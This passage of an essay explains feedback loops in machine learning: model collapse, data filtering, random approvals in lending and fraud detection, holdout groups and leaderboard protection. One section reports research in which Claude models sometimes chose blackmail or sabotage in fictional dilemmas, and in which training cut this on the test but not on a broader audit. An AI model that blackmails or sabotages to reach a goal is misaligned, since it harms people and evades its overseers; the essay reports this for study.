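| Completing sentences by searching for the likeliest text | 80% | 13 | From 2.5 to 5.7 |

The object classifier stayed stable even though it always gave its top label. Classifiers that fit their training data very closely tend to reproduce the original proportions in ambiguous cases, much as a random labeller would. The loop made the classifier slightly more biased, but its accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points because the dataset grew tenfold.

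In the activities task, human labels were 70 per cent female, but the first model's were 90 per cent female. This 20-point error puts the limit above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. Activities that skewed male became more male in the same runs.

Beam search, which looks for the most likely text, pushed repetition past the theoretical limit, probably because its calibration error isn't guaranteed to stay small. But it also reduced the share of toxic completions from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent. In the human data the share was 23 per cent, so the loop was moving the model further from its source in a direction most people would welcome.

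Taori and Hashimoto then trained the text model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data and behaved more like a sampler. This cut the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, from 32 to 599. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing the explanation than for fixing the problem.

### Model collapse

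In those experiments people kept adding data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people stop. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for each short block of text. The continuations made up an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had that model write another dataset, and repeated the process.

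Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but recognisable account of church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned very high probability, along with some to which it assigned very low probability. Penalising repetition did not help and roughly doubled perplexity.

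The decline was limited, however. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity in this experiment rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, they found only minor degradation. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they reviewed, including unlimited growth in average error, any growth at all, and the loss of rare cases.

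### Why rare cases go first

If a model has learned its data perfectly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, a topic that makes up one document in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The next model then has no training data on that topic, so neither it nor any later model can write about it. A topic with ten documents has only about a 0.004 per cent chance of vanishing in the first generation. After ten generations, about 84 per cent of the one-document topics and about 18 per cent of the ten-document topics will have disappeared.

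A bell curve shows how variety shrinks more generally. Draw n numbers from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, and draw the next n numbers from the new curve. The simplest fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average, the fitted variance is therefore slightly too small:

σ² × (1 − 1/n)

After t generations it is σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, half the variance has gone after 69 generations.

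Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 20 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent fall leaves 96 per cent of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical chain again loses half its variance in about 69 generations. The average across chains stays at σ² because a few chains have enormous variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this makes the average a poor guide, since developers of large models can afford to run only one chain.

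With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, halving the variance would take almost 700,000 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for text and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before total collapse became noticeable. This is much less reassuring about rare topics, because a topic with one document has about a 37 per cent chance of vanishing whether the dataset has a thousand documents or a trillion.

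### Keeping the old data

Old web data generally remains available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two uses of model-written data, replacing the old data and adding to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, error on held-out stories kept rising, and it rose faster when the models wrote with less randomness. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, error stayed level or fell.

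The comparison gave the same result for a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which each model labels data for its successor. Let c be the first model's error. If new labels replace the old ones, each round adds fresh noise worth c, and the error after n rounds is cn. If the labels accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the data, and its effect on squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is

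c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. Dataset size is not the whole explanation, because error still grows without limit if each round replaces everything with a larger set of model labels. The table gives errors as multiples of c, and its last row applies the same reasoning to human labels.

| What happens to the data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
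|---|---|---|
| Model labels replace the old data, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
| Model labels replace the old data, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Model labels join the old data | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Human labels join the old data | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but model labels are still no substitute for human ones. After a hundred rounds of model labels, the error is 63 per cent higher than at the start, whereas the same number of human labels would have cut it by 99 per cent.

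### When old data are not enough

Accumulation protects some kinds of model but not others. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that it protects models that meet standard smoothness conditions, provided each round has enough samples, even as the human share of the data approaches zero. They also deliberately designed models for which it fails. In one case, the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being bad, even though half its training data are still original. They think neural networks mostly satisfy the smoothness conditions, at least approximately.

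A pipeline can also fail before the final model is fitted. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study the common practice of selecting a few promising variables and then fitting a model to them. Using a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, they had each model label the data for the next. The selected genes drifted away from those chosen using real labels. Fitting the final model to real labels could not repair this, because the useful genes had already been dropped. Keeping old data helps only if the pooled labels still rank the right variables highest. If the ranking has reversed, more data of the same kind makes the wrong variables more likely to be selected.

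Fresh human data are a stronger safeguard than old data alone, even when developers can't tell them from generated data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of unlabelled real and generated samples. Any fixed share of real data in each new batch eventually brings the estimate to the truth, just as a persistent signal does in Hardt's recursion. The share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

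Improvement can again be slow when most of the data is generated. If less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated mean improves about as fast as with real data, so twice as much data halves the squared error. If 90 per cent is generated, the update rule implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data. Detecting and removing generated samples would therefore still be valuable, even though collapse can in theory be avoided without it.

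Developers also train their models on the output of other developers' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network showing which models learn from which. They define collapse as error far higher than training on the same amount of human data would give. A model can avoid collapse without training on human data if the model it learns from is stable. But a model that learns from both a good source and a model trained only on its own output will collapse too. A developer that buys generated data therefore needs to know what its supplier's model was trained on.

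### Filtering brings the objective back

Developers rarely train on generated data without filtering it. They keep the samples that pass some check, such as a grammar tool, a model judge or a test of whether code runs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on data filtered this way can produce a better model than the one that generated the data.

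In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. Another model, trained on up to 60,000 real digits, scored the generator's pictures, and the highest-scoring tenth became the next training set. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 digits scored 17.6. Without the filter, quality fell badly, and with weaker filters it levelled off early or declined.

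The improvement came from outside information. The best filter was trained on 60,000 real digits, and its selections passed some of that information to a generator trained on only 500. In a second experiment, a small language model got better at summarising news when the researchers kept only the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. That filter relied on the human-written summaries, and developers often have no such reference answers.

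Yi and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, repeated filtering moves the model towards the answer built into the filter. If that answer is slightly wrong, the model first improves, because filtering removes noise, and then stalls or gets worse as it inherits the filter's error. A stricter filter speeds up this process.

Choosing a filter means choosing an objective, even if the training formula doesn't include the filter's score. Suppose half of a model's answers are padded and half are concise, and all are equally good. The filter passes 60 per cent of the padded answers and 40 per cent of the concise ones. Even if each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, the odds of a padded answer grow by half every round. After five rounds, 88 per cent of answers are padded, and after ten, 98 per cent. A reward model with a length bias, used as the filter, could produce this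 drift without any reinforcement learning.

Filtering can also undo the protection that comes from keeping old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that can see only its own patients' records and checks generated records against them. Records of unfamiliar kinds of patient look wrong, so the hospital discards them. The paper proves that if each round favours samples near a fixed target, variety eventually disappears even when the developer keeps all earlier data.

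Filtering can make data lose variety quickly. Keeping the half of a bell curve nearest its centre removes 86 per cent of the variance. If each round adds one filtered batch to everything collected so far, and the next model fits a bell curve to the whole pool, only about 15 per cent of the original variance remains after nine rounds. The mathematics is the same whether the target is what users prefer or what one hospital has seen. Qiao and colleagues reduced this loss by combining reference information from several institutions without sharing their raw records.

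Checking each sample can miss a problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments in which a model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. A model trained on that data acquired the preference, even after researchers filtered the data. The preference did not transfer when the two models had different origins, which suggests that it was carried by statistical patterns that only a closely related model could learn.

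### What deployed models show

Leading models have improved greatly, for example in their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, while developers have used more synthetic data. This is strong evidence against the prediction that generated text on the web would soon make new models useless.

The continued improvement of models does not show that the generated data were harmless. Developers also increased computing power, improved their training methods and collected more human text over the same period. Meta's Llama models, for instance, went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 15 trillion in three versions. Nobody can compare today's models with equally large ones trained on the same web without its model-written pages. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading laboratories have also stored human text from the earlier web, so they are much closer to adding generated text to human text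 than to replacing it.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error will not grow without limit but that models will lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. An average score could easily hide such a loss. Suppose 1 per cent of a test's questions concern rare subjects, and a new model's accuracy on them falls from 60 to 30 per cent while its accuracy on the rest rises from 80 to 85. Its overall score still rises by more than four and a half points. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare cases often matter most to marginalised groups, so a model that changed in this way would serve those groups poorly despite its higher score.

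Measuring rare categories separately would help, but a simple count can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained small image generators on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and the previous generator's output, with random noise added to some of that output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label pictures of other items as bags, which kept the count up while recognisable bags became rarer.

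## What breaks a loop, and what does it cost?

Some remedies suit only one kind of loop. Police departments can discard a share of the crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled areas, chatbot developers can pool old comparisons with new ones, and companies that train on web text can keep the human-written part. Other methods work on almost any loop, and most of these produce evidence that the model did not influence. Collecting that evidence causes losses or harm, such as bad loans or patients going without care.

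### Approving a few refusals at random

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, then picks 50 of them at random and lends to them anyway. Forty repay, so the lender estimates that 80 per cent of the 1,000 would have repaid, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If it needs at least 80 per cent of a group to repay, this estimate is too uncertain to show whether it should lend to the rest. Lending to 200 would cut the margin to about 5 points, but at the same repayment rate 40 borrowers would default instead of ten.

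Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. If pᵢ is the chance that the lender approves applicant i, and yᵢ is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of repayers is

Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

summed over the approved applicants. Applicant i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then adds yᵢ/pᵢ, so the average contribution is yᵢ. The chances can differ between applicants as long as the lender knows them and none is zero. An applicant whom the lender would never approve adds nothing to the sum, and no weight can correct for that.

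Ordinary lending data violate this condition on a large scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, which rejected 86 per cent of them. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, learning from the outcomes of decisions made with a fixed threshold produces a worse rule than the best one available. In its simulations, a very strict starting threshold made the learned rule useless. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) shows that some random decisions may be necessary during learning even if the best final rule is deterministic.

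People's inconsistency can supply some of the randomness. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) weights past hiring decisions in this way and notes that the method depends on noise in the selection process. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) checked that human recruiters had some chance of picking every applicant its models chose. It estimated that the company would hire 32 per cent of the applicants picked by a model that did not explore and 27 per cent of those picked by one that did, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters' picks. Exploration lowered the hiring rate by about five points but left it well above the recruiters' rate. However, the weights were estimates and would be wrong if recruiters acted on information missing from the files.

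### What the random cases cost

Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe applied this method to card fraud. Stripe adapted it from online advertising, the main example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). In online advertising, an advert's position affects what people click and whether they return to the site.

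In the simplest version, Stripe lets through a random 5 per cent of the payments it would otherwise block. In Manapat's invented example, the model would block 100,000 out of a million payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds got low scores and went through as normal. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 per cent, a figure that Stripe could not calculate if it blocked every suspicious payment.

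Letting through obvious fraud wastes money, so Stripe can let through more of the payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 10,000 of those with the highest fraud scores. But each of those high-scoring payments then counts 10,000 times in the estimates, and Stripe's first running estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day window. The sampled payments also have to be independent. Because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, Manapat suggests randomising whole checkout sessions instead of single payments.

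Approving applications at random can be expensive for a real lender. Kozodoi had data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 per cent went at least three months into arrears, compared with 39 per cent of the loans Monedo approved normally. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have produced. The random group also included people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway. If it normally accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, its historical range, then roughly 73 to 84 per cent of the people it would have refused went into arrears, which suggests that its refusals were mostly sound.

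The lender also got a test set that its earlier decisions had not filtered. In Kozodoi's simulations, testing a model only on accepted borrowers produced an estimate that about 1 per cent of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure was 21 per cent.

A lender can reduce the cost of approving rejected applicants at random by excluding the least creditworthy. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender whose loan officers sorted rejected applicants into marginal and "egregiously" uncreditworthy. Software then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for approval. The sample was 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. The extra loans seem to have made money, though much less than ordinary ones. Applicants selected for approval were more likely to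 keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry, but they also reported more stress and depression.

The officers followed only 53 per cent of the instructions to approve, because their pay rewarded caution. They presumably approved the applicants they trusted most, so the repayment records do not represent all the marginal applicants. The experiment also provides no information about the "egregious" group, whose chance of approval was zero.

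The South African lender did not tell applicants that chance played a part in its decisions. Withholding this is easier to defend when chance can only help applicants, although a loan that somebody can't repay does them little good. Releasing some high-risk defendants at random would fill gaps in court records, but much of the risk would fall on potential victims of new crimes, who never agreed to the experiment. Detaining people at random would be indefensible and would not even fill the gaps. Sending a few police patrols to random streets seems a small sacrifice for finding out what the forecasts miss, but stopping random people on those streets would be much harder to justify.

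### Leaving some people outside the model's influence

A holdout group is a random set of people or cases that a model's outputs do not directly affect. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users with a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure the algorithm's effect on political tweets in 2020. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, for example, it increased the reach of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167 per cent and of Liberal politicians' tweets by 43 per cent. The study found no evidence that the algorithm favoured the far left or far right over moderates.

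The held-out group never had the algorithm, so it avoids a problem with the later experiment on X, in which people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them before it was turned off. But held-out users still saw posts shared by users who had the algorithm, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the comparison had become part of the loop.

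*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes holdout groups for medical risk scores. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent risk without treatment and a 10 per cent risk with full treatment, and doctors treat patients in proportion to the predicted risk. Retraining may settle on a prediction of 30 per cent, which is accurate but leads doctors to treat the patient less than they should. With a holdout group, doctors treat some patients without seeing a score, and the next score is trained on data from those patients. Patients who got a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because the score influenced who went untreated.

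A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Let h be the extra cost to each held-out patient, and suppose that errors in a score trained on n patients cost every other patient c/n. For a large population of N, the total cost is roughly

hn + cN/n

This is lowest when n = √(cN/h), so a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large.

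Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Using published figures and synthetic data, they estimate that the best holdout group is about 10,000 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years. Their figures imply 17 to 32 extra cases among the women held out, depending on which of the paper's two values for the risk without a score is used. If nobody had a score, there would be 600 to 1,200 more cases in total. All these numbers may be too high, because in their formula they seem to have confused the 37 per cent of risk that aspirin removes with the 63 per cent that remains.

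The total cost of using holdout groups can provably grow more slowly than the population, while the cost of never updating the score, or of retraining it on patients whose care it influenced, grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof of both results assumes that true risks drift gradually and that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes.

Their ethical argument is based on this result. A bad update harms patients throughout the population, whereas a holdout group limits the harm to a few. The argument is most convincing when the condition is mild and usual care is good, as with tooth decay. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. It also treats one patient's loss as a fair exchange for another's gain, which a held-out woman who develops pre-eclampsia might well reject.

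Doctors can also undermine the method by learning how the score behaves and applying that knowledge to held-out patients. A hospital can reduce this risk by having different doctors treat the two groups.

### Limiting what a test reveals

Developers can also weaken a loop by learning less from each test. In an ordinary Kaggle contest, every submission gets a precise score on hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor could use these scores to climb the rankings without studying the problem. The competitor submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 58 per cent on those labels, but only 50 per cent on new ones.

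The Ladder's rule of publishing only scores that beat the previous best by a set margin mostly prevents this. A failed submission reveals little, and with a margin of one percentage point the published score can improve at most 100 times. For k submissions and n hidden labels, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Under Kaggle's method, leaderboard error can reach the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of holdout examples. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that error by ten, but multiplies the Ladder's limit by only 1.26.

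Competitors get no feedback on small improvements until these add up to the margin the Ladder requires. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the top ten hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder is harmless than that it helps. The protection weakens if a competitor opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

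*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. Its "reusable holdout" is a set of test data that analysts can consult only through a program. If a result from the training data also holds in the test data, the program confirms it. Otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added. Analysts can check an enormous number of results this way, but only a limited number can fail to hold in the test data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this limit grows with the square of the test set's size, so doubling the test data allows about four times as many failures.

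Both methods guarantee only that a reported score is close to what the model would get on unlimited new cases from the same source, scored by the same rule. The lender that refused all self-employed applicants would still get an excellent score, and so would a chatbot that guesses on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers. If using the model changes the source of the data, the guarantee doesn't cover later cases.

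### Keeping an audit separate from training

One way to catch a badly chosen measure is to compare it with another that has different faults. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic. Claude models had sometimes chosen blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas where it would help them reach a goal. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided such behaviour. This cut misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3 per cent, and using a larger set of these responses cut it to about 1 per cent.

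The problem looked nearly solved on that test, but a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour did not show the same improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training on conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them was more successful. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling those in the test, and the resulting model did best overall on the audit. Because Claude wrote much of the training material and the audit was automated, the material and the audit may share some blind spots.

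An audit also loses its independence once a developer uses it to choose between models, even if no model is trained on it. As on Arena, part of the winner's lead is luck. If the audit's errors are as large as the real differences between the candidates, luck accounts for about half of the lead. Dwork and colleagues describe it as well known that test data can lose their independence when someone tests many models and reports only the best.

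Anthropic's dilemmas were no longer a fully independent test, because the researchers had compared many kinds of training data by their results on the dilemmas. The dilemmas therefore influenced the choice of method even when the training data looked nothing like them. The separate audit is better evidence that the advice conversations worked. If Anthropic chose its next training method by that audit, it would need another audit to check the result.

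A careful developer needs one measure for training, another for choosing between models, and a third, the audit, that nobody consults until the choice is final. If a failed audit blocks a release and the team adjusts the model until it passes, the team is also using the audit to select the model. Replacing audits is expensive, but each would stay useful longer if the people running it reported only a pass or a fail.

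### Records that expose a loop

A rising score can come from a better model, easier cases or a feedback loop. To tell these apart, a developer can run the old and new models on the same cases, including some picked at random so that neither model influenced the selection. If the new model does better on the ordinary cases but not on the random ones, a loop is a likely explanation.

A loop can also make a sound method look worse. Manapat recounts that when Stripe retrained its fraud model after a year, using the same method and the same amount of data, the results were much poorer. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model, which had been blocking fraud and so had changed the data used to train and test the second.

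Developers need to start keeping the following records before they deploy a model, because many of them are impossible to reconstruct later.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The model's score, its recommendation and the final decision | Finding cases where people overruled the model |
| The chance of each random decision, saved at the time | Giving each random case the right weight |
| The same facts, in the same form, for accepted and refused cases | Comparing the two groups |
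| The date of every change to the model, threshold or rules | Separating changes in policy from changes in people |
| Any treatment or other action that followed | Estimating the outcome without the model |
| The source of each text and label, and any model suggestions the labeller saw | Separating human evidence from the model's own output |
| Every version tested, including those discarded | Estimating how much of the winner's lead is luck |

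LendingClub's public files record rejected applications and funded loans inconsistently. *Hidden Tails* notes that the files give the amount requested for rejected applications, but for loans the company made, they give an amount that it may have reduced. The two groups' credit scores are also in different forms. A model could easily mistake these differences in record-keeping for differences between the applicants.

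Unrecorded reasons for decisions cause similar trouble. In Kozodoi's example, staff reject an applicant because of a court judgment that is not among the model's inputs. Anyone who later estimates that applicant's chance of approval from the files will get it wrong.

With good records, Stripe can use one set of weighted payments to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions it runs. However, repeatedly choosing the best model on the same payments risks overfitting to them, which is the problem the Ladder addresses, so Stripe should hold back some of the random cases until the final comparison.

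Even a few random cases can expose a large error. Suppose the lender that refused all 400 self-employed applicants had approved 20 of them at random, and 18 had repaid. Its model predicted a repayment rate of 70 per cent. If that were right, the chance of 18 or more repaying would be only about 4 per cent. Adding these loans to the ten old ones would have raised the estimate to 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent. That is above the lender's threshold, so it would have started lending to the self-employed the following year. The random approvals would have cost it two defaults.
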